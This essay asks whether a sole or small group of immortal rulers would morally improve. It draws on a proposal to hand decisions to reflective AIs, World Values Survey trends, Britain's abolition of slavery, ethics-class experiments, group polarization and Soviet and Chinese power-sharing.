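A ruler who distrusted both himself and his subjects might prefer to leave the future to something wiser. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity as a whole should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral philosophy and keep revising their views. These systems would act on any moral truths they found. If there were none to find, they would decide as a parliament of moral theories would, with each theory holding seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection.

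He doesn't want to do this yet. The AI systems would first have to show that they had no hidden motives, were good at philosophy, had consistent preferences, and wouldn't lock in their current values. They would also have to be far more intelligent than people and to have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. He suggests that people might keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space.

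Bentham's Bulldog opposes giving humans a permanent veto. He compares it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would only make Carlsen play worse. He also expects people to reject the advice they most need. For example, he thinks they would probably ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously.

A ruler who followed this proposal but kept a veto would not have given up power. If he gave up the veto too, he would no longer control what happened, but his subjects would have no more control than before. Like Charles V, he would have handed power to a successor, though a better one. The AI might then let people govern themselves, and Bentham's Bulldog expects that it would if self-government were really best. But he also suspects that democratic participation is valuable only because of the decisions it leads to. If people have a right to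 a say whatever they would decide, the ruler had no right to hand over that power.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If a sole ruler were the only person who could start that process, he would still effectively have a veto. Letting his subjects start it would mean accepting a binding limit and giving them real power.

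The ruler would also choose the AI. Bentham's Bulldog suggests preventing power grabs by requiring AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, and he would ask professional philosophers whether the systems were good at philosophy. Neither check would do much to constrain a ruler who owned all the companies and appointed the philosophers. He would probably choose an AI that agreed with him, as he would with his advisors. He could then give up power in good conscience, and the AI would carry out his values more consistently than he had.

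It is also unclear why a ruler who ignored an AI's moral advice would let the AI act on it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already leave the future to later generations whose values they don't share, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor despite disagreeing with them on some things. But people leave the future to later generations mainly because they die, and chief executives have competitors, so a ruler who could live forever without rivals would have neither reason to give up power.

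A ruler might still hand over his power to an AI if he knew his own weaknesses. Someone who wants to save money but always spends it can have it taken out of his pay before he sees it. Similarly, a ruler might trust an AI's judgment in general but expect to balk whenever it recommended a sacrifice or something strange. If he handed over all the decisions at once, he would need to be brave only once. But he would have to want whatever is best, not just the things he already thinks are good.

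Even then, he could find reasons to delay giving up power. Bentham's Bulldog sensibly says that nobody should hand over power until they are sure the AI is safe, but he adds that leaving power with humans is risky too, because they have often locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. A ruler who enjoyed his position could easily remember the risk from AI and forget the risk from human rule. He could always order another test of the AI, and he would decide whether it had passed.

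## Does the history of moral change show values converging?

Long-serving rulers rarely came to care much more about other people, but whole societies have reversed their views on some moral questions. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves. Today slavery is illegal in every country, and governments that torture people usually deny it. If societies changed by learning and reasoning, a ruler with centuries to think might change in the same way alone.

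Peter Singer explained in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) how reasoning could widen people's moral concern. He thought that concern for others evolved because it helped people's relatives and those who could return a favor. But people who live in groups have to justify what they do with reasons that others could accept, and "because it's good for me" is not such a reason. Someone who argues that his family's interests matter then finds it hard to explain why another family's don't, and the same difficulty comes up with other tribes, other races and eventually animals. Singer compared starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator without being able to see the top.

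A ruler with secure power doesn't have to justify himself to anyone, so he may never begin the kind of reasoning that can widen moral concern. To begin it, he would have to want reasons that his subjects could accept.

Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that values have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, deserve respect and shouldn't suffer needless violence or coercion. Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer compares this trend to science, where societies that once had very different creation stories have come to agree about the age of the Earth.

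On Huemer's explanation, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbors and notice some of their society's mistakes, but nobody has to see the whole truth. John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers found it easier to go further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they argue better and often have influential jobs.

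This mechanism relies on new people taking over. A ruler who lived forever would have no successors to notice what he had missed, and no reformer could become influential without his permission. He could still take the same small steps himself over several centuries if he kept hearing from people who had already taken the next one.

### Would the trend look like progress to anyone else?

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the history we are judging shaped our own values, so we naturally think that values have improved. Someone with different values could see the same centuries as a decline. For example, if American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian might regard the absence of those hundreds of millions of happy lives as an enormous loss.

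MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that history had to turn out this way. If China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners found it useful to agree. Neither cause would necessarily continue if human labor had no economic value.

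Huemer's best reply is that attitudes to slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage have all moved in the same direction, for centuries and in nearly every country. He thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if each change had a separate cause unrelated to morality. This is a good argument against pure chance, but a single cause could have moved many attitudes at once. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) suggests several, including similar technologies and economies, lessons learned from past disasters, the need to cooperate across borders, and people's wish to be consistent. A ruler could learn from disasters and try to be consistent, but he wouldn't need to cooperate with anyone.

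Another philosopher, Nathan Cofnas, attributes the trend largely to self-interest. Arvan (2021) argues in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* that this explanation has a gap, because self-interest could have led people to the truth if rational self-interest required liberal values. But even if Arvan is right, his argument would not apply to a ruler with secure power, just as Gauthier's argument for keeping fair agreements does not.

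Agreement between countries would be better evidence if they had reached it separately, but many didn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that numerous countries abolished slavery under British pressure, and that Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war to democracies. They also describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy. After years of pressure from the US government, the church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a divine revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely. A sole ruler's subjects could come to share his values in much the same way, and he might take their agreement as a sign that he was right.

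Huemer also disputes the suggestion that humans are built to become more liberal once they are safe and prosperous. He points out that aristocrats were the safest and most prosperous people in earlier societies, and they were usually the ones oppressing everybody else. This is a reason to doubt that security would make rulers kind.

### What surveys have measured

The World Values Survey has tracked people's values in many countries since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used it to argue that economic development pushes societies in a common direction, away from tradition and obedience and toward personal choice. In *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021), Christian Welzel reports that "emancipative values", which favor individual freedom and equal opportunity over deference and conformity, are rising in every region, though faster in some than in others. He thinks governments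 that promote nationalism and religious loyalty can slow this change but not stop it.

According to Welzel, better living conditions and more education make people want to run their own lives. But people form these values when young and mostly keep them, so societies change mainly as the young replace the old, and an immortal ruler would never be replaced.

Countries can all move in the same direction and still grow further apart. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) discusses an analysis of the survey from 1981 to 2022 that found this pattern. The analysis covered 40 questions and about 406,000 people in 76 countries. The variation between countries' average answers grew by 28 percent overall, by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience, and by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Neighboring countries became more alike while regions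 drew apart, and the largest gap opened between rich Western countries and everyone else. Answers to 13 of the 40 questions didn't diverge. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s but not detectably more so in the 2010s.

Some of this divergence could be temporary. Suppose 20 percent of people in one country and 10 percent in another accept homosexuality. Suppose also that the odds of acceptance (the number who accept it divided by the number who don't) double every decade in the first country and grow by 30 percent every decade in the second. After 30 years, acceptance is 67 percent in the first country and 20 percent in the second, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 47. After 200 years, both countries are above 95 percent. We can't tell from four decades of surveys whether countries are moving toward the same values at different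 speeds or toward different values.

On some questions, however, countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent to 18 percent, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32 percent to 49 percent. In Hong Kong, the share who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from about 19 percent to 52 percent, but it fell slightly in Canada, which grew richer at a similar rate. Talhelm suggests that wealth can help people live by the values they already had. He doesn't think this applies to everything, since birth rates fall almost everywhere as countries develop. But if he is right about values, making one person richer than anyone in history might only help that person act on what they already cared about.

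*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimists better evidence. The researchers examined 33 moral questions in surveys from 94 societies and asked 965 Americans and Greeks which arguments could support each side. Worldwide, opinion tended to move toward the side with better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, with a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match). The odds that someone considered homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every decade.

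There were exceptions. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, even though arguments about fairness favor it. In the 35 societies with data on whether parents may beat their children, the odds of approval rose by about 15 percent per decade. There are also fewer than 33 independent tests, because homosexuality and premarital sex were each covered by two surveys and so appear in the data twice. Still, this is decent evidence that arguments influence opinion in many cultures. A more recent comparison, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, reports a related trend in ordinary manners. Newer data should help, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page lists an eighth wave for 2024 to 2026.

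Strimling and colleagues also have a model of how arguments spread. It divides people into liberals, who respond only to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and conservatives, who respond just as readily to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Let *d* be the chance that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion in a given period, *s* the chance that a conservative who disagrees finds it convincing, and *q* the share of liberals in the population. If *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who already hold the opinion that harm, fairness and liberty favor, then in each period the share among conservatives grows by

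d·s·q·(l − c)

Conservatives change their views because they keep hearing from liberals who have already changed theirs. If there are no liberals, *q* is zero and the conservatives don't change. A ruler who found an appeal to authority as convincing as an appeal to fairness would be a conservative in this sense. If everyone around him were like him, he could listen to arguments for 1,000 years without becoming more liberal.

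### How Britain ended slavery

Surveys began too late to cover the greatest moral changes. Britain's abolition of slavery is a good one to study because the records are detailed and historians have debated its causes for generations. The main explanations are moral argument, organized public pressure, revolts by enslaved people and economic interest.

Argument clearly changed some individuals. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay contest on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, knew little about the subject, and was horrified by what he read. He won, and on the way to London afterward he decided that if the essay was true, somebody should end the slave trade. He spent much of the rest of his life trying to end it.

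Parliament was harder to convince. Clarkson and 11 others, most of them Quakers, founded a committee against the trade in 1787. William Wilberforce put the case to the House of Commons in 1789, and members heard detailed evidence about the ships, but they voted the proposal down in 1791. The next year the campaigners delivered 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and hundreds of thousands of people gave up sugar grown by slaves. The Commons then voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled. By then, members of both houses had heard nearly all the main moral arguments. Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807, and it allowed slavery to continue in the Caribbean for another generation.

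Rebellions by enslaved people made it riskier to delay abolition. People enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, defeated a British invasion in which thousands of soldiers died, and founded Haiti in 1804. The violence at first frightened many British politicians away from reform. But after tens of thousands of people rebelled in Jamaica in 1831 and the authorities executed more than 300 of them, it became harder to believe that slavery could continue peacefully. The Reform Act of 1832 also reduced the planters' influence in Parliament, and new petitions collected well over a million signatures. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833.

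Historians disagree most about the role of economic interest. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once the sugar colonies had become less valuable to it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Britain abolished the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for 60 years. If Drescher is right, Britain as a whole acted against its economic interest. But Parliament still looked after the slaveholders. It paid them £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's annual budget, and gave the people it freed nothing. It also made most of the freed people work for their former owners for several more years.

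These causes also depended on one another. Without the moral argument, Clarkson would have had nothing to organize people around. But a ruler without opponents would face no petitions he had to answer, no boycott that could hurt him and no revolt that could succeed. Like Parliament in 1789, he would be free to reject a strong moral argument.

He would at least have less to lose than those members of Parliament, some of whom owned plantations and many of whom feared for Britain's trade. As with Leopold's rubber, a ruler with AI workers wouldn't need the forced labor, so arguments against slavery might persuade him much faster, unless he enjoyed owning people.

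Swiss men are a more encouraging example, because they alone could decide whether to share their power. In 1959 about two-thirds of them voted against letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971 about two-thirds voted in favor. They faced no revolt, and the women couldn't vote them out. However, women had marched on the capital, nearly every other European country had already changed its law, and the men lived with the people they were excluding. Even so, men in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of local elections until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990. A ruler would have no foreign countries to embarrass him and no court that could overrule him.

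### Victims who can't protest

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of that. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. This happened during the century in which attitudes to women and racial minorities improved most. So someone who cares about animals can't say that cruelty has simply declined.

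Animals have human advocates, as enslaved people did, and those advocates have won some bans on small cages. But animals can't apply pressure themselves, so their treatment depends unusually heavily on whether argument and sympathy move the people who profit from them or eat them. Most people have heard that factory farms are cruel and have so far gone on eating meat.

Unlike chickens, a sole ruler's subjects could speak, which is an important difference, but they would be just as unable to force him to change. His digital servants might be even worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that designers could make such minds enjoy their servitude and never complain. If designers did this, no complaint from the servants would ever prompt the ruler to reconsider how he treats them.

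### What argument does by itself

If studying moral arguments made people much better, we would expect ethics professors to behave better than other professors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups in a series of studies, summarized in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2021), and found that ethicists did not behave better overall. They were no better about giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers, and they were no less likely to steal library books. Philosophers who worked on ethics in 1930s Germany were no less likely to join the Nazi party.

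Ethicists' opinions differed from other people's. In one survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust, 60 percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the other professors, and the difference was not statistically detectable. These comparisons can't show what the ethicists would have been like without their training, but they suggest that a ruler could become an excellent moral philosopher, reach better conclusions than he started with, and go on living much as before.

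Public deliberation can also change opinions. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, discussed five political issues in moderated small groups and questioned experts. Compared with a control group, they moved closer together on some of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees, for example, fell from about two-thirds to about a third. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that about a year later the participants voted differently from the control group, apparently because they had become more engaged with politics.

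So a few days of good discussion can have effects that last for a year. But the participants had agreed to hear opponents who were their equals, under rules that none of them controlled. A ruler with centuries to think could arrange thousands of such discussions, though he could also remove any participant he disliked.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports the best test of whether ethical arguments change behavior. The researchers assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a short article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed the argument for 50 minutes and could also watch a video. A few days later, 43 percent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared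 with 29 percent of the charity group.

The researchers checked campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 28 percent before the class to 25 percent after it, and from 52 percent to 45 percent among purchases of $4.99 or more. The charity group's purchases didn't change. Something other than the argument may have changed the students' behavior, because all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and about half the students had started watching the video, which included footage of factory farms.

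In their 2021 study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues used teaching assistants with varied diets and showed the film to only half of the discussion groups. Meat fell from 30 percent of purchases to 23 percent, and the film made no detectable difference. This suggests that reading and discussion are enough to produce a small effect, although the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes.

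An average can hide different reactions. A fall from 28 percent to 25 percent could mean that every student ate slightly less meat, or that about one meat eater in nine gave it up and the rest did not change. The difference matters when there is only one ruler. In the first case he would improve a little, and in the second he would have a one-in-nine chance of reforming completely. If he had that chance every time he took such a class, he would have a 90 percent chance of reforming after twenty classes.

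But each class wouldn't give him a fresh chance. Someone who has ignored the argument five times is probably inclined to ignore it, and he may have thought of better excuses by then. The effect of a class can also fade. Jalil and colleagues followed 215 students at Occidental College for a year after half of their economics classes had a lesson on how meat affects the climate and health. Among the students who had the lesson, meat fell from about 58 percent of purchases to about 54 percent, but it was back to roughly its old level by the end of the year. If a ruler reacted the same way, he could hear the argument once a decade for 1,000 years and end up no better than he began.

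## Does reflecting as a group help?

A ruler who has learned to ignore an argument may find it harder to ignore a person he can't dismiss. If he shares power, as the executives in Hadshar's scenario do, his co-rulers can contradict him without risking their lives. They might correct his thinking, and if they didn't, they could still outvote him.

### Equals who disagree

A lone dictator is likely to end up among yes-men who depend on him for everything. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, suggests that co-rulers with different views could challenge one another and so reflect better. Its author expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one ruler to between 10 and 100, but says the essay's figures are very sensitive to guesses.

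Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that people are much more willing to disagree with a group when even one other person does. Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the students went along with the rest only about a quarter as often. A ruler might likewise find it easier to voice private doubts about his group's creed once someone else had done so.

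A lone ruler could order a courtier or an AI to argue against him, but this may not work as well as sincere disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people had more original thoughts about a problem when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate.

Philosophers disagree about how much less confident you should become when someone disagrees with you. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Two rulers who disagreed about whether digital servants deserve rest might also become less confident. But Adam Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each can conclude that the other has poor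 moral judgment. A ruler could similarly respect a colleague's skill as a strategist but give no weight to the colleague's moral opinions.

Differences in temperament might also help. *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025), an outline of a paper in progress, suggests that a society with both warriors for justice and kind, empathetic people is more likely to reach the correct moral outcome. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, adds, drawing on their work, that most unusual moral visions are mistaken but a few turn out to be advances. A council of five is unlikely to include someone whose unusual vision is right.

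AI could make up for this if even one ruler asked it to build the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought's author guesses that between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 would do so. The chance that a group of ten includes such a person is 65 percent at the higher rate and 0.1 percent at the lower.

All these benefits depend on the rulers differing from one another and spending time together. The author warns that people who seize power together are likely to be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds, such as employees of one AI lab. They might also retreat into separate circles of friends and flattering AI advisors, which would leave ten rulers no better off than ten lone dictators.

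### Outvoting the worst ruler

Some optimists about sole rulers accept that a small group would be safer, because averaging several people's wishes would remove most of the risk that horrible values prevail. Suppose one in 20 potential rulers wants others to suffer. There is then a 5 percent chance that a sole ruler wants this. If five independently chosen rulers decide everything by majority vote, the chance that at least three of them want it is about 0.12 percent.

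The voting rule matters a great deal, though. There is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five wants others to suffer, and if each ruler runs a fifth of the world as he likes, that person can make life terrible for everyone in his fifth. The rulers are also unlikely to be independent draws. If a cruel founder picked the other four because they were like him, five rulers would be no safer than one.

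A majority vote would also block good wishes that few members share. If Bhutan's fourth king had needed the votes of four conventional monarchs, he might never have been able to give up his power. Averaging, which doesn't require anyone to reflect, makes a decent outcome more likely but could rule out a near-best one that only one member recognizes.

### Groups of like-minded people

Discussion can make a group's views more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

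Psychologists call this group polarization and explain it in two main ways. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor, including some they hadn't thought of. They also want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, so the participants weren't only showing off. AI advisors could give a ruling group the arguments its members had missed, but they couldn't as easily stop the members from competing to seem the most committed.

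The effect appears among judges as well as volunteers. The Progressive Policy Institute describes research on American courts in which all-Republican three-judge panels reached more conservative decisions and all-Democratic panels reached more liberal ones. These judges were experienced, had heard lawyers for both sides and couldn't easily lose their jobs, which suggests that expertise and job security aren't enough to prevent polarization.

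But groups don't always polarize. The voters whom Fishkin brought to Texas in 2019 moved closer together, and Bzdek (2026) notes in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that experts from both parties had vetted the voters' briefings. Sunstein (2000) observed that Fishkin's groups don't polarize systematically, and credited the balanced materials. *Deliberative Distortions?* pools many discussions from events of this kind and also finds no routine polarization.

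Unlike Fishkin's voters, a ruling group would choose its own members and briefings. Sunstein (2009) warns that when a group cuts itself off and learns to discredit outsiders, nothing stops its members from polarizing further as they talk. Rulers could also keep talking to one another for centuries, much longer than the Colorado groups' brief meetings.

A group that becomes more extreme doesn't always become worse. Clarkson's committee against the slave trade was a small group of like-minded people, and they were right. Discussion among rulers who already care about their subjects might make them care more. So polarization mainly makes it matter more who is in the group at the start.

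In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described a different danger, which he called groupthink. He thought members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans. His best-known case is President Kennedy's decision in 1961 to back an invasion of Cuba by about 1,400 exiles, whom Cuban forces defeated within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, had opposed the plan in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not speaking up. Robert Kennedy had told him that the president had made up his mind and that Schlesinger shouldn't push any further.

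Later evidence for Janis's theory is mixed. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups with domineering leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but that the groups' closeness made no difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historical decisions and found that poor procedures predicted groupthink better than closeness did. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that political calculation explained Kennedy's decision better than a wish for harmony.

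If these critics are right, friendship among rulers matters less than whether one of them dominates the discussion. Kennedy seems to have learned this. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he consulted many of the same people but stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely.

### Two ruling parties judge their dead leaders

Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks, his colleagues announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, and they dropped the charges against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom he had accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. His colleagues are unlikely to have changed their values so quickly. Some had probably long disagreed with him but hadn't dared to say so.

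At the end of 1955 the Soviet leaders set up a commission to investigate Stalin's purges. It found that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. The leaders then argued about what to tell the party. Vyacheslav Molotov, who had signed many death lists, wanted to stress Stalin's achievements. Khrushchev warned that prisoners coming home from the camps would tell people about the purges anyway.

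On February 25, 1956, Khrushchev told a closed session of the party congress that Stalin had encouraged a cult of himself, ordered loyal communists tortured into false confessions, and deported entire nationalities. He recalled a colleague saying that a man who visited Stalin as a friend never knew whether he would go home or to jail.

But Khrushchev credited Stalin with defeating his early rivals in the party. He didn't mention the famine that had killed millions after the state forced peasants onto collective farms, or his own part in the purges in Moscow and Ukraine. He didn't question the party's right to rule alone, and that November the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary.

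China's leaders took longer to judge Mao, who died in 1976. In June 1981 the party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's history. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, supervised the drafting. The committee called the Cultural Revolution the worst setback since 1949 and held Mao chiefly responsible for it. It also said the party had been entirely wrong to condemn Peng Dehuai in 1959.

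About 4,000 officials had discussed a draft, and many wanted a harsher verdict on Mao. Deng refused because he thought discrediting Mao would discredit the party. The committee therefore ruled that Mao's achievements came first and his mistakes second. It also defended the 1957 campaign against "rightists", which Deng had helped to run, conceding only that it had gone too far. Like the Soviet leaders, the committee did not challenge the party's monopoly on power.

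In both cases, the leaders were most willing to condemn what the dead man had done to people like themselves. They disagreed about how much to blame him, but they all benefited from the system he had left them, so none of them had a reason to challenge it. Colleagues can expose each other's errors where their views differ, but a group that owned the world might argue sincerely for centuries about how to treat its subjects without anyone asking why the group should decide.

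The leaders' motives weren't purely moral either. Joseph Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that the struggles to succeed Stalin and Mao had more to do with settling scores than with competing visions of the future. The revisions still did some good, since innocent people left the camps and officials whom Mao had purged got their jobs back. But the leaders' mixed motives make the revisions weaker evidence that ruling groups improve their values by thinking together.

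Both revisions also had to wait until the dominant man was dead. Most of Mao's colleagues joined in condemning Peng while Mao was alive and reversed that judgment only after his death, although Gill (2023), in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, questions the image of colleagues who always cowered before a dictator. If medicine had kept Stalin and Mao alive for another thousand years, their parties might never have reconsidered. A group of long-lived rulers could correct a dominant member only by standing up to him while he was still in the group.

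### How shared rule collapses

A ruling group may not share power for long. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that when a dictator agrees to share power with his allies, no independent authority can enforce the agreement, because such an authority would limit the power they all want to keep. The allies can enforce it only by threatening to remove him if he breaks it.

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how a leader can then use his position to take power from his allies a little at a time. They can try to deter him by threatening a coup, but they can't always see what he is doing, and they could die if a coup fails, so they may let small or ambiguous steps pass. Each step makes the next one safer for him, and if he takes enough of them, his allies can no longer threaten him credibly. Svolik calls the result an established dictatorship.

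Suppose that sharing power is worth 100 to each ally, living under one man's rule is worth 60, and a failed coup is worth nothing. The allies should then attempt a coup only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of success. If that chance starts at 80 percent and each power grab by the leader lowers it by 4 points, he is safe after five grabs. If his allies have a 30 percent chance of noticing each grab in time to stop him, his chance of completing all five is about 17 percent. If a leader tried this once a century, shared rule would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

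Stalin's rise is the main example in Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). After Lenin died in 1924, Stalin was one of seven full members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, and several of the others were better known. He allied with some of them to defeat the rest, then turned on his allies. By the end of 1940 he was the only one of the seven still alive. One killed himself, and Stalin had the other five killed.

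Shared rule lasted longer in China after Mao. PRI (2022) summarizes an argument by Leber and colleagues that an agreement to share power held for more than three decades because of an old guard of senior figures. These figures had experience and loyal followers of their own, so they could restrain a new leader if they trusted one another enough to act together. But the old guard gradually died out, and in 2018, under Xi Jinping, China abolished the limit on presidential terms. Long life might therefore help preserve shared rule in one respect, since colleagues who could restrain a leader would live as long as he did.

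AI could also supply the independent authority that Boix and Svolik say is missing. The rulers could jointly train an AI to enforce their agreement, one that none of them could change alone. It could watch for small steps like the ones Stalin's colleagues missed, and it would have no reason to fear the ruler taking them. But if one ruler's engineers secretly controlled that AI, he could remove all of his colleagues at once instead of in small steps, leaving nobody who could tell him he was wrong.
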